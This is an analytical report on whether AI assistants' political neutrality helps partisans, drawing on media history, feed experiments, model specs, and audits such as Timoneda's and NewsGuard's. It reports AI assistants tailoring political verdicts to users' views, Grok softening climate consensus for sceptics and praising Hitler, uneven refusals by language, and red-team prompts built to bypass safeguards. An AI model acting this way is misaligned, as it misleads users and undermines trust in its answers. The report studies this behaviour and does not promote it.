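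Partisan radio also existed under the doctrine. ICPSR's *Rediscovering how mid-century conservative talk radio influenced American politics* describes research by Engist and colleagues, who found that conservative shows added almost two points to the Republican vote for Congress in counties where they were newly aired. Partisan shows can win votes without changing listeners' minds about policy. Amarasinghe and Raschky (2024) found that counties with more exposure to Rush Limbaugh, the most popular conservative host, voted more for Donald Trump in 2016 and 2020, but his show seems mainly to have fitted listeners' existing beliefs into a single conservative story.

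The history of the Fairness Doctrine counts against the idea that neutrality in general empowers partisans. But the doctrine bound every broadcast station, so it is a poor test of what happens when one source stays neutral and others don't, as when an AI assistant abstains while campaigns and websites remain free to argue.

### Fox News beside its neutral rivals

Fox News comes closer to that situation. It launched in October 1996 as a conservative channel alongside CNN and the broadcast networks, which presented themselves as impartial. Local cable companies added it at different times, for reasons that had little to do with their customers' politics. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect* (2007), compared voting in 9,256 towns, about a fifth of which had the channel by November 2000. The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns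 with Fox than in comparable towns without it. The towns that later got Fox had shown no such shift in earlier elections.

DellaVigna and Kaplan put the national effect of Fox News at about 200,000 votes in the 2000 presidential election, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes in Florida. They also estimated that the channel persuaded 3 to 8 per cent of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, counting as a viewer anyone who recalled watching in the past week, or 11 to 28 per cent, counting only people who watched for a full half-hour. The second range is higher because the same votes are divided among far fewer viewers. Part of the effect came from conservatives who would otherwise have stayed at home.

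These figures measure what a partisan entrant gained in a market of mostly neutral competitors, but they don't show that the competitors' neutrality caused the gain. If CNN had argued openly for the Democrats, it might have countered Fox's influence or driven more conservatives to Fox. Fox's effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, so other sources may weaken a partisan outlet's influence whether or not they take sides.

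A neutrality rule that covers only some outlets can also push political material to the others. The equal-time rule survived the repeal of the Fairness Doctrine, and in January 2026 the FCC (2026) stressed in guidance that the rule could apply to late-night and daytime talk shows. The law firm Covington (2026) advised that such shows could no longer assume the news-interview exemption covered them. In February, Stephen Colbert told viewers that CBS's lawyers had blocked an interview with James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas. CBS replied in a statement printed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it had only given legal guidance and suggested ways to offer time to Talarico's rivals.

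The show put the interview on YouTube, where the rule doesn't apply. JURIST's *US dispatch* reports that the interview drew more than 8 million views and roughly $2.5 million for Talarico. Although the row must have attracted many of those viewers, the rule seems to have given him a large advantage over the other candidates, which it was meant to prevent. Broadcasters were still disputing the guidance that summer, in NAB's *Equal Opportunities Reply Comments* (2026).

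### Facebook dismisses its editors

In 2016 Facebook showed users a list of popular news subjects called Trending Topics. Software proposed the subjects, and a small team of contractors, many of them trained journalists, checked that each concerned a real event and wrote a short description. That May, a former member of the team told the technology site Gizmodo that colleagues had kept out stories popular with conservatives. Facebook investigated and found no systematic bias. It reported that the team had approved liberal and conservative topics at almost the same rate, but in late August it dismissed the contractors and gave software a much larger role.

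Within days, the list promoted a false report that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. *Washington Post* journalists then monitored the list for about three weeks and found five invented stories and three seriously inaccurate ones. Facebook closed Trending Topics in 2018.

This sequence matches the critics' account better than anything in the history of broadcasting. A company under pressure to prove its neutrality withdrew human judgement, and fabricated political news took some of the space. The evidence is thin, because nobody had counted false stories in the same way before the change, and nobody measured whether readers believed them. The editors had also been checking whether events had happened, not saying which candidate was better, so the episode is a warning against giving up verification in the name of neutrality.

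### Whether a feed can be neutral

Social media companies use algorithms to choose most of the posts users see, usually favoring those users are likely to click on, share or reply to. A chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows, looks like the neutral alternative. Researchers have compared the two kinds of feed in large randomized experiments.

When Twitter introduced its ranking algorithm in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of users on the old chronological feed. In a study published in 2022, Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, several of them Twitter employees, used this group to measure how much ranking increased the reach of politicians' posts. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada, it raised the reach of Conservative politicians' posts by 167 per cent and that of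 Liberals' posts by 43 per cent. The researchers could not explain the difference. Elon Musk did not yet own the company, and a formula that promotes popular posts can favour one side without anyone intending it.

Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test the chronological feed on about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users around the 2020 US election. Over three months, people given the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw about 15 per cent more political content, over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, though from a low starting point, and much less uncivil language. Critics of neutrality would predict the increase in unreliable material, but the change of feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarization, so more exposure to partisan content need not mean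 more influence. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election in ways that reduced misinformation, so the chronological feed might compare better with the algorithm in ordinary times.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on current issues, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. They were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasised, such as crime and immigration, which is a form of agenda-setting.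 Their party identification and feelings towards the other side didn't change. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change in any of these attitudes.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users 27 per cent more posts from political activists and 58 per cent fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed did. New users of the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would have stayed in their feeds after a return to chronological order. A chronological feed can therefore preserve an algorithm's earlier influence. Only about 1,200 participants had chosen the chronological feed before the study, and they may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

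The feed experiments support a limited version of the critics' claim. Ranking by popularity involves no judgement of a post's politics or accuracy, yet on X it helped activists and disadvantaged news organisations. But Gauthier and colleagues caution that their results depend on the platform owner's preferences, so X's algorithm in 2023 may not even have been designed to be neutral.

### Meta's retreat from politics, and its return

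Meta tried something close to abstention when it began to reduce political content in Facebook's feed in 2021. In 2024 it also stopped recommending political posts on Instagram and Threads from accounts that users didn't follow. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2023 that, after the Facebook changes, views of established news publishers had fallen more than views of outlets that users trusted less, and complaints about misinformation had risen. If that is right, reducing political content across the board favored the less trusted outlets. But the report relied on internal company data without a published comparison group.

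In January 2025 Meta began to recommend political content again and announced the end of its American fact-checking programme, in which outside organisations had rated the accuracy of posts. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the fact-checkers had been politically biased. Meta replaced them with Community Notes, in which users write corrections and the platform displays those that people with differing views rate as helpful. Free Systems describes these changes as part of a longer pattern in which platforms seek neutrality and adjust to political conditions.

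The effects measured so far provide little evidence about partisan influence. Meta reported that mistaken removals of posts in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, while bullying and violent content on Facebook rose slightly. Those figures concern enforcement of the platform's rules, but fact-checkers had dealt mostly with false posts that didn't break them. To learn whether partisans benefited, researchers would need to compare how far similar false stories spread with and without a fact-check.

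### Whether a state can require neutrality

Senator Josh Hawley proposed a law to enforce "political neutrality" on internet platforms. In *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest*, Samples and Matzko (2020) compare his proposal with the old rules for broadcasters. They warn that officials used those rules against their critics, as in the early 1930s, when regulators took a Los Angeles station off the air after its owner, the preacher Bob Shuler, had helped to force out local officials.

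In 2021 Texas barred the largest platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida restricted how platforms could treat political candidates and news organisations. Industry trade groups sued. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. The majority also explained that the First Amendment protects the editorial judgement a platform exercises when it compiles a feed by its own standards, and that a state can't override that judgement just to improve ideological balance.

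The majority in *Moody* relied partly on a 1974 case in which the Court struck down a Florida law giving candidates a right of reply in newspapers. The justices in that case feared that editors would avoid controversy to escape the obligation, as the FCC later concluded broadcasters had done. The *Moody* majority left open whether the First Amendment also protects a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and applies no standards of its own. A platform that exercises less judgement may therefore have a weaker claim to protection.

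### Ranking other people's speech and writing one's own

In the two cases that best fit the charge against neutrality, Trending Topics and ranking by popularity, a platform had to fill its space with material that other people had written. If such a platform stops favouring reliable material, whatever attracts the most attention moves up, and activists and hoaxers are good at attracting attention.

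An assistant that declines to take a position has no space to fill in this way, because it writes its own answer. It can use the room a verdict would have taken to explain the evidence or the opposing arguments. Hall makes the same distinction, arguing that AI companies are closer to authors than to curators, which makes them more responsible for what an answer contains. Hall also suggests that people may be more open to political cues from an assistant because they treat it as an adviser. A bias in the assistant's writing could therefore do more harm than a similar bias in a feed.

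The difference is smaller when an assistant searches the web before it answers. It then chooses among other people's pages, much as a feed chooses among posts, so partisans may still be able to supply the facts in its answer even if they can't influence its verdict.

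## Tests of deployed assistants: what they are told to do and what they do

How often an assistant abstains depends mostly on its developer, which trains the model and sets its rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules that resemble Andrew Hall's proposal that assistants stay neutral on contested questions and be firm on settled ones. In tests, most assistants have been firm on settled questions but much less consistent about staying neutral on contested ones.

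### The written rules

OpenAI publishes rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a model asked a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. But it should clearly state that genocide and slavery are wrong, and it should avoid "false neutrality" wherever there is no valid opposing view. OpenAI's example is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, which a model should simply answer with yes.

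When a question has several serious answers, the model should give each one space in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". This is close to weight-of-evidence reporting, but acceptance and evidence can conflict. If half the public believed that a vaccine was dangerous and almost no evidence supported them, the belief would deserve several sentences based on its acceptance but hardly any based on the evidence. The rule on factual questions suggests that evidence should take priority.

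OpenAI accepts part of the critics' case. It tells its models never to avoid a topic just because it is controversial, on the grounds that refusing to discuss one "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". But it applies this reasoning only to refusals. If a user asks whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, the model should give a typical balanced answer, with a paragraph for each side and the trade-offs at the end. OpenAI acknowledges that some people will object to neutrality on matters they consider morally wrong.

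Users and businesses can change this neutral default. A user can ask for the case for either side. A business that builds a product on an OpenAI model can instruct it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI concedes that the people using that product may not know about the instruction. A partisan group could presumably do the same, within OpenAI's separate usage policies. In ChatGPT itself, OpenAI forbids outside customisation that would introduce biases or omissions and so undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

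On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and the protection of human agency. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. Objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but a model should not assume they want one just because they would probably like to hear it. An August update had already clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). That guidance matters when a user asks a question based on a false claim from a campaign.

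Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules.

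Anthropic's equivalent is a document it calls Claude's constitution, published in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to show the reticence people expect of a civil servant or a mediator. On a question like the ethics of abortion, where reasonable people disagree, Claude should offer balanced information and generally not volunteer an opinion. If someone asks for its opinion directly, it can decline while admitting that it has one. Anthropic adds that this doesn't excuse false balance, and that Claude should say so plainly when the evidence is clear, even if some people won't welcome it.

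Google has relied more on refusals. Before the 2024 elections it restricted the election questions that its assistant would answer, including some simple factual ones. xAI's leaders, by contrast, presented Grok as an alternative to assistants they considered too "woke". After an early audit found that Grok leaned left, they promised in 2023 to make it more politically neutral. Timoneda notes that by 2025 Grok's answers to a fixed set of questions had moved to the right. In July of that year xAI briefly instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and withdrew the instruction after Grok praised Hitler on X.

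In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

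In principle, the order therefore requires firm answers on settled facts. The order itself is not entirely neutral, since the only ideology it names as an example of dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. It directly regulates only the models that agencies buy, but a company that also sells the same model to the public has a reason to comply everywhere. One of the order's examples of bias is a model that objected to misgendering someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's rules include nearly the same case and require the model to answer that misgendering would be acceptable in that case.

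China goes further than the United States. Its rules for generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers national unity. The European Union's obligations for general-purpose models concern transparency and systemic risk, not political content.

### Scripted users with different politics

Timoneda's audit, published in September 2026, tested how six AI models handled political questions. Three were commercial: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and xAI's Grok 4.3. Anyone can download the other three: Google's Gemma 4 (a separate product from Gemini, Google's main assistant), Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Timoneda ran these three locally and reached the commercial models through the interfaces that programmers use. ChatGPT and other consumer apps can add their own instructions and filters, so they may behave somewhat differently.

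Each of the 7,500 conversations followed a script. A simulated user said hello, explained why a topic was on their mind, and revealed a view of it over several messages. Timoneda randomly assigned that view. On abortion, for example, the user could be strongly or moderately conservative, undecided, or moderately or strongly liberal. The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice more for a direct answer, without hinting at which answer they wanted. In a further set of conversations, the user asked the question without revealing anything first. Timoneda ran fifty conversations for every combination of system, topic and type of user, which produced 22,500 answers.

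The five topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism, and whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The pizza question was a control, because a developer has no reason to stop its model from agreeing with people about it.

Two of the tested models, GPT-5.5 and Claude, classified each answer by whether it took a position and, if it did, scored the position from 0 to 10. On abortion, 0 meant illegal in all cases and 10 meant legal in all cases. Timoneda's refusal rates include balanced answers, so they measure abstention in general, but an answer that endorsed a compromise as the system's own view counted as a position. The two models agreed 94 per cent of the time, and Timoneda left out the answers on which they disagreed. A human coder who checked a sample of 700 came within one point of their scores in 78 per cent of cases, which makes the scores reliable enough to show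 large differences between systems but not small ones.

### Who gets an answer on abortion

| System | Answers taking no position | Average positions across the groups of users (0–10) | Timoneda's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 | Engager |
| DeepSeek | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 | Conditional engager |
| Mistral | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 | Conditional engager |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 | Conditional engager |
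| Claude | 92% | Few positions, mostly moderate | Selective abstainer |
| Gemma | 100% | None | Abstainer |

GPT-5.5 rarely abstained. It told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, and its answers to strongly conservative users averaged near the middle of the scale. Even when the user had revealed nothing, it took a position 98 per cent of the time, with an average of 6.79. OpenAI instructs its models to answer moral questions of this kind without taking a stance, and GPT-5.5 clearly departed from that. Some of the answers to conservatives may have been close to balanced, since endorsing a compromise counts as a position, but this can't explain the average of 8.40 for strongly liberal users.

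Gemma, by contrast, took no position in any of its 900 answers on abortion. It usually began by setting out both sides at length, and when pressed it replied that the question had no objective answer.

Claude took a position in 48 of its 139 answers to strongly conservative users, or 35 per cent, and in about 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else. Some of these conservative users got a liberal answer and some a conservative one, so Claude wasn't simply agreeing with them. Timoneda's data can't show why Claude took positions more often with this group, but the treatment was uneven, and Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed.

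DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok usually abstained, but when they took a position, it shifted towards the user's side. DeepSeek shifted the most, telling strong conservatives that abortion should be illegal in almost all circumstances and most other users roughly the opposite. Grok's positions ranged from strict prohibition for strong conservatives to slight restriction for strong liberals.

These last results rest on small numbers because a system that abstains four times in five leaves few positions to compare. DeepSeek took 178 positions that Timoneda could analyse, Grok 122 and Claude only 65. Timoneda tested whether the pattern would hold if every missing answer had pointed in the direction that weakened it most. On abortion, only GPT-5.5's tendency to follow the user survived this very demanding test. The best-supported finding about agreement with users therefore concerns the one commercial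 system that rarely abstained.

The counts also exclude the earlier part of each conversation, in which users revealed their views and read the system's replies before asking whether abortion should be legal. The judges scored those replies too, in an analysis that Timoneda had not planned in advance. DeepSeek's reply to the user's last statement averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals. Mistral's averaged 3.65 and 8.26. Both systems then declined about three-quarters of the direct questions. A user who had just read a sympathetic reply might not have noticed that the system then declined to take a side.

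Several systems behaved differently on Catalan independence than on abortion. Claude abstained evenly, in 96 per cent of its answers. DeepSeek answered most users and agreed with most of them, while Grok leaned towards keeping Spain united whoever was asking. GPT-5.5, Gemma and Mistral behaved much the same on both questions. A system's abstention on abortion is therefore weak evidence of what it does on other contested questions.

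All six systems tended to agree with the user about pizza, including Gemma and Claude. They were evidently able to adapt to a user's opinion, so Timoneda concludes that their restraint on abortion is a policy and not an inability. But "policy" here means whatever training has produced, and some of that may be accidental. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a model can learn to agree with users without anyone having decided that it should.

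Written rules do little to prevent this kind of unevenness. A user can screenshot a partisan answer and attribute it to the company, and reviewers can notice that a model refuses too often. But a liberal who gets a balanced answer from Claude can't know that a conservative got a verdict. Almost nobody sees both conversations, so the difference usually goes unnoticed.

### What an average score hides

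Many earlier tests gave models a political questionnaire and reported an average position. Suppose that 50 liberals and 50 conservatives ask three assistants about abortion. The first never takes a position, and the researchers score each abstention as 5. The second always endorses the same moderate compromise, which also scores 5. The third gives every liberal an answer that scores 9 and every conservative an answer that scores 1. All three average 5, so they would all appear centrist in a study that reported only the average.

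The three assistants would have very different effects on partisan influence. The one that abstains adds no verdict to what campaigns have already told people. The one that endorses the compromise pulls both groups towards the middle, if it influences them at all. The third agrees with each side's supporters, which is a form of what Fisher and colleagues call reflective neutrality. This helps partisan actors on both sides, even though the assistant appears perfectly neutral on average.

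In February 2026, Timoneda ran the same abortion script on Grok 3, an earlier release. Grok 3 seldom took a position until the user had pressed twice. It then took one with 56 per cent of strong liberals and 68 per cent of moderate liberals, but with far fewer conservatives. Its positions leaned towards the user's side, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives.

By July, Grok 4.3 had stopped agreeing with liberals. Its positions with strong liberals averaged 4.7 at the first question and 3.9 by the last. It still agreed with conservatives, averaging 3.58 with moderate ones and 0.83 with strong ones, and it answered them more often than Grok 3 had. Yet if abstentions count as 5, the overall average fell only from 5.10 to 4.72, which many auditors would dismiss as noise.

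The comparison is limited because Timoneda hadn't registered the February test in advance, only one model judged these answers, and nobody can repeat it now that xAI has withdrawn Grok 3. It also can't show whether xAI intended the change or caused it by accident while changing something else, but the direction of the change matches what the company's leaders have said they want. Grok was also the only system whose answers about gun control followed the user's views on abortion, though the user hadn't mentioned gun control before.

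The choice of questions also affects averages. Timoneda cites one study that placed 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian quarter of a popular political quiz, and another in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. A model may agree that "the rich should pay more" but reject a particular tax, as many voters do. A model's left-leaning quiz result can therefore mislead readers about the advice it gives people.

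### Firmness on settled questions

On climate change and Nazism, the critics' fear that neutral assistants would treat settled questions as open was mostly unfounded. All six systems condemned Nazism to every type of user, including one who had expressed sympathy for the Nazi period. When given no information about the user, each system averaged at least 9.6 out of 10 on climate change, where 10 meant that warming is serious and caused by humans. GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave practically the same answer to strong sceptics as to people who accepted the science. Timoneda found the same pattern on vaccine safety.

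The exceptions were Grok and Gemma. Grok's answers averaged 8.35 for users who strongly accepted the evidence and 6.78 for strong sceptics. Most of its answers to sceptics granted that humans cause climate change but played down how serious it is. About a quarter called the warming mostly natural. Each time a user pressed Grok for a direct answer, its answers moved back towards the scientific consensus by 0.85 points on average, so a sceptic who asked only once would have got the answer furthest from the consensus.

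When Gemma took a position on climate change, it was accurate, but it did so in only 52 and 58 per cent of its answers to the two groups of sceptics, compared with at least 96 per cent of its answers to everybody else. Timoneda counts Gemma among the systems that held firm, which seems generous, because it gave clear answers less often to the people most likely to have met misleading material than to people who already agreed with it. Timoneda puts silence and two-sided answers in the same category, so it is unclear how many of the remaining answers to sceptics gave false balance and how many avoided the subject.

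In the July 2026 study *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon tested directly for false balance by checking whether models weaken their statements of scientific consensus when a user sounds doubtful. The study covered three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Cheon kept each question the same but varied the user's accompanying remarks, which were neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Across the 135,000 responses, Cheon counted phrases that asserted the consensus, phrases that hedged and phrases that presented the matter as a two-sided debate.

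None of the models gave falsely balanced answers on climate change. Llama used nearly three times as many phrases asserting the consensus with strong sceptics as with neutral users. Qwen also asserted the consensus more often with sceptics, though in a softer tone, and Mistral's answers barely changed. Counting phrases is a crude measure, but in a separate check, a judge who compared pairs of Llama's answers found the one written for the sceptic more assertive 64 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

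To find out why, Cheon also applied a simple classifier to the numbers that each model computes as it processes a prompt. The classifier distinguished neutral users from strong sceptics perfectly in Llama and Qwen, but scored only 72 per cent in Mistral. Mistral's answers may therefore have held steady because the model barely detected the scepticism, which gives little reason to expect the same steadiness elsewhere. Mistral did become more assertive when the user grew more sceptical over five turns, ending in open conspiracy theory.

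The other models had weaknesses that a single question would not have exposed. When the user was sceptical, Llama rebutted climate myths more firmly but vaccine myths slightly less firmly. Over five turns on climate change, its statements of basic fact weakened by 0.38 points while its corrections of myths strengthened by 0.50. These opposite changes again largely offset each other, so the average for all its answers hardly moved, from 2.63 to 2.54. Qwen's answers weakened by 0.22 points overall.

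These models are much smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, so Cheon's results are weak evidence of how often the main assistants fail. As in Timoneda's results, retreat on settled science was the exception. Cheon's results also suggest looking for it in long conversations and on topics other than climate change, which researchers and developers have studied most.

### When companies grade themselves

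Developers run their own tests for political bias. In October 2025 OpenAI described one with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from five political angles, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. One of its models graded the answers for faults such as expressing a personal opinion, covering one side more fully or inflaming the user's view. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors. It also estimated from real traffic that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias.

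The 0.01 per cent figure looks tiny partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If about half a per cent of ChatGPT's responses were political, as in the Claude data, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be 2 per cent of the political ones. With Zu's broader figure of 3.9 per cent, it would be about 0.3 per cent. Both shares would be low, but not negligible for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

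Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, uses pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as one for an essay supporting a Democratic policy and one for an essay supporting the Republican alternative. A model scores well if it helps equally with both. Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.1 at 95 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97, Grok 4 got 96, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 89 and Meta's Llama 4 got 66.

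Anthropic wrote the questions, set the standard and supplied the grader for its test, so the test could favor its own product. But it published the test so that others could run it, and it ranked two competitors above itself, which is some evidence of good faith. Timoneda's study has a similar problem because both judges were also test subjects, but they came from rival companies, and the main results held when Timoneda used either one alone.

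A more serious limitation is that both companies' tests use single messages and vary the slant of the request, without giving the model any information about the user. They can't detect whether a model's answers change once someone's politics become clear over several messages. An assistant that wrote equally good essays for both parties would also score well on Anthropic's test even if it told every conservative that abortion should be illegal and every liberal that it should be legal. So Grok 4's high score and Grok 4.3's tilt towards conservatives don't necessarily conflict, even apart from the difference in version.

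To address Timoneda's criticism, a developer could run the published scripts on each new release and report what share of users got a position, whether that share or the position itself depended on users' politics, and what users could infer from an abstention. The cost is modest, and outsiders could repeat the test. The report would at least reveal a change like Grok's, which a company's single bias score could easily miss.

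OpenAI's October 2026 rule against guessing what users want to hear addresses the same behaviour. When Timoneda collected the data, neither OpenAI's published rules nor Anthropic's description of its even-handedness test covered how a model should treat a user whose politics it had inferred. Finding out whether the rule has made a difference would require repeating the experiment on newer models.

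### How much assistants abstain, and with whom

On abortion, the six systems abstained in an average of 73 per cent of their answers. When the user had revealed nothing, five of the six abstained at least 98 per cent of the time. Critics are therefore right that abstention is common on a classic contested question. But the average gives Mistral Small as much weight as GPT-5.5, which almost never abstained and whose developer, OpenAI, has one of the largest audiences of any developer. If the consumer version of ChatGPT behaves the same way, the share of *people* who encounter abstention is probably well below 73 per cent.

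Assistants also abstain less when users press them on whom to vote for, the question campaigns care about most. NPR found in November 2026 that four of five chatbots listed candidates to vote for when pressed. ChatGPT's offer to compare candidates by Adam Johnson's own criteria was already close to this, since an assistant that has a voter's priorities and the candidates' positions can easily produce such a list. The list might reflect only what the voter asked for, or also how the assistant described each candidate or which sources it found, and the voter would have trouble telling the difference.

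A test of five chatbots can't show how often this happens to ordinary voters, few of whom will press as hard as a reporter. Timoneda's users also pressed, always exactly twice. Other research that Timoneda cites found that arguing over several turns produced two to three times as much agreement with the user as asking a direct question. People who argue with an assistant about politics are probably more partisan than average, so the users most likely to argue it out of neutrality may already have a side.

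Language matters as well as persistence. Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh reported in 2025 that Google's chatbot had refused to answer 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin when they asked in Russian, but only 19 per cent when they asked in English. It refused outright, even though many of Putin's actions are matters of record. People who ask about Putin in Russian are more likely than English speakers to follow Russian state media, so the chatbot refused most often when the users had the most state propaganda to check.

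## Audits of sources: whose material reaches the user

An assistant that endorses no candidate still relies on outside sources for its facts, and partisan actors can gain whether or not it answers. It may repeat a campaign website's claims when it discusses a race, and the user may go straight to that website if it refuses. Auditors have begun to measure how often partisan actors gain by checking which sources assistants cite and which false claims they repeat.

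### How a web page becomes an answer

An assistant gets its information from the model's training, which stops at some date, and from the web. When a question concerns something recent or obscure, the assistant writes search queries, a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and software copies passages from some of them into the text the model reads before it replies. The model then combines the passages into an answer, usually with links.

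A partisan page can get through at any of these steps. The search engine may rank it highly because few other pages match the query, and the model may then treat it like a newspaper. Even a model that identifies the page correctly may leave out who published it, so a claim that a reporter would have attributed to a lobby appears as fact. The links also don't fully show where an answer's claims came from. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes research at Washington University in St. Louis, which found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews.

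Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd developed the idea of a data void to explain how a bad page can top search results when no good page competes with it. Breaking news creates some voids. When a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, few people had ever searched for the town, so those who wanted to blame left-wing activists had little competition in the search results for a few hours. Other voids form around a phrase that only one side uses, so anyone who searches for it finds that side's pages.

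People can see that something is wrong when a search returns a thin or strange page of results, but an assistant can write as fluently from three bad pages as from thirty good ones. It can also warn the user that it found little, as ChatGPT warned Adam Johnson about a Senate candidate in West Virginia. Lawfare argues that the false claims AI models absorb are now a greater danger than the ones they invent, because state-backed outlets imitate legitimate media and tailor their pages to search engines, often to get false claims into the models.

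### When assistants stopped refusing

The longest series of tests comes from NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites. Its staff pick false claims that are spreading in the news and test the leading assistants on each one. Euronews (2025) describes the three prompts they use as a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt designed to get around the assistant's safeguards.

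In NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024), ten assistants repeated false claims 18 per cent of the time, corrected them 51 per cent of the time and gave no real response 31 per cent of the time. A year later, NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that 35 per cent of responses repeated false claims and that there were no non-responses, which leaves 65 per cent for corrections.

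For every 100 prompts, the assistants gave 31 fewer refusals, 17 more falsehoods and 14 more corrections. If they handled all the other prompts as before, they got only 45 per cent of the newly answered ones right (14 of 31), compared with 74 per cent of those they already answered (51 of 69). That would make sense if they had been refusing the questions they were most likely to get wrong.

Whether users were better off depends on how much a repeated falsehood harms them compared with how much a correction helps. If a refusal counts as zero, a correction as a gain of 1 and a repeated falsehood as a loss of *h*, the assistants scored 51 − 18*h* per 100 prompts in 2024 and 65 − 35*h* in 2025. The two scores are equal when *h* is 14/17, or about 0.82. If a repeated falsehood harms a user as much as a correction helps, the assistants did slightly more good in 2024, when they refused more often,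 by 33 points to 30.

This result is fragile, because NewsGuard's figures swing a good deal from month to month.

| Audit | Repeated the falsehood | No response | Corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

If the comparison ends with NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), refusals fell by 26 points, while falsehoods rose by only 2 and corrections by 24. On those figures, the change did net harm only if a falsehood does more than 12 times as much harm as a correction does good. It is hard to believe that the assistants became so much worse in the following month.

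A likelier explanation is that NewsGuard tests new claims each time. With ten claims in an audit, a single one that fooled every assistant on every prompt would add 10 points to the falsehood rate. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that it tests claims in the month they are spreading, and that assistants begin to cite corrections as reporters publish them. An audit in a month of fast-moving news therefore catches more data voids. In NewsGuard's June 2025 audit, the claim that assistants repeated most often was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran during its war with Israel. This claim was based on flight-tracking data that few reporters can have had time to examine.

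Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that between the August audits, developers also made the assistants more willing to answer and connected them to the web, and that each change improved some answers but spread misinformation in others. An assistant that had stopped refusing but couldn't search the web might have made different mistakes.

A refusal is a good outcome when somebody asks for help promoting a hoax, but NewsGuard's monthly fail rate counts non-responses as failures along with falsehoods. On that measure, the assistants' fail rate fell from 49 per cent to 35 over the year. In its press release (NewsGuard (2025)), the company nevertheless announced that the average fail rate had doubled, which is roughly true if only falsehoods are counted.

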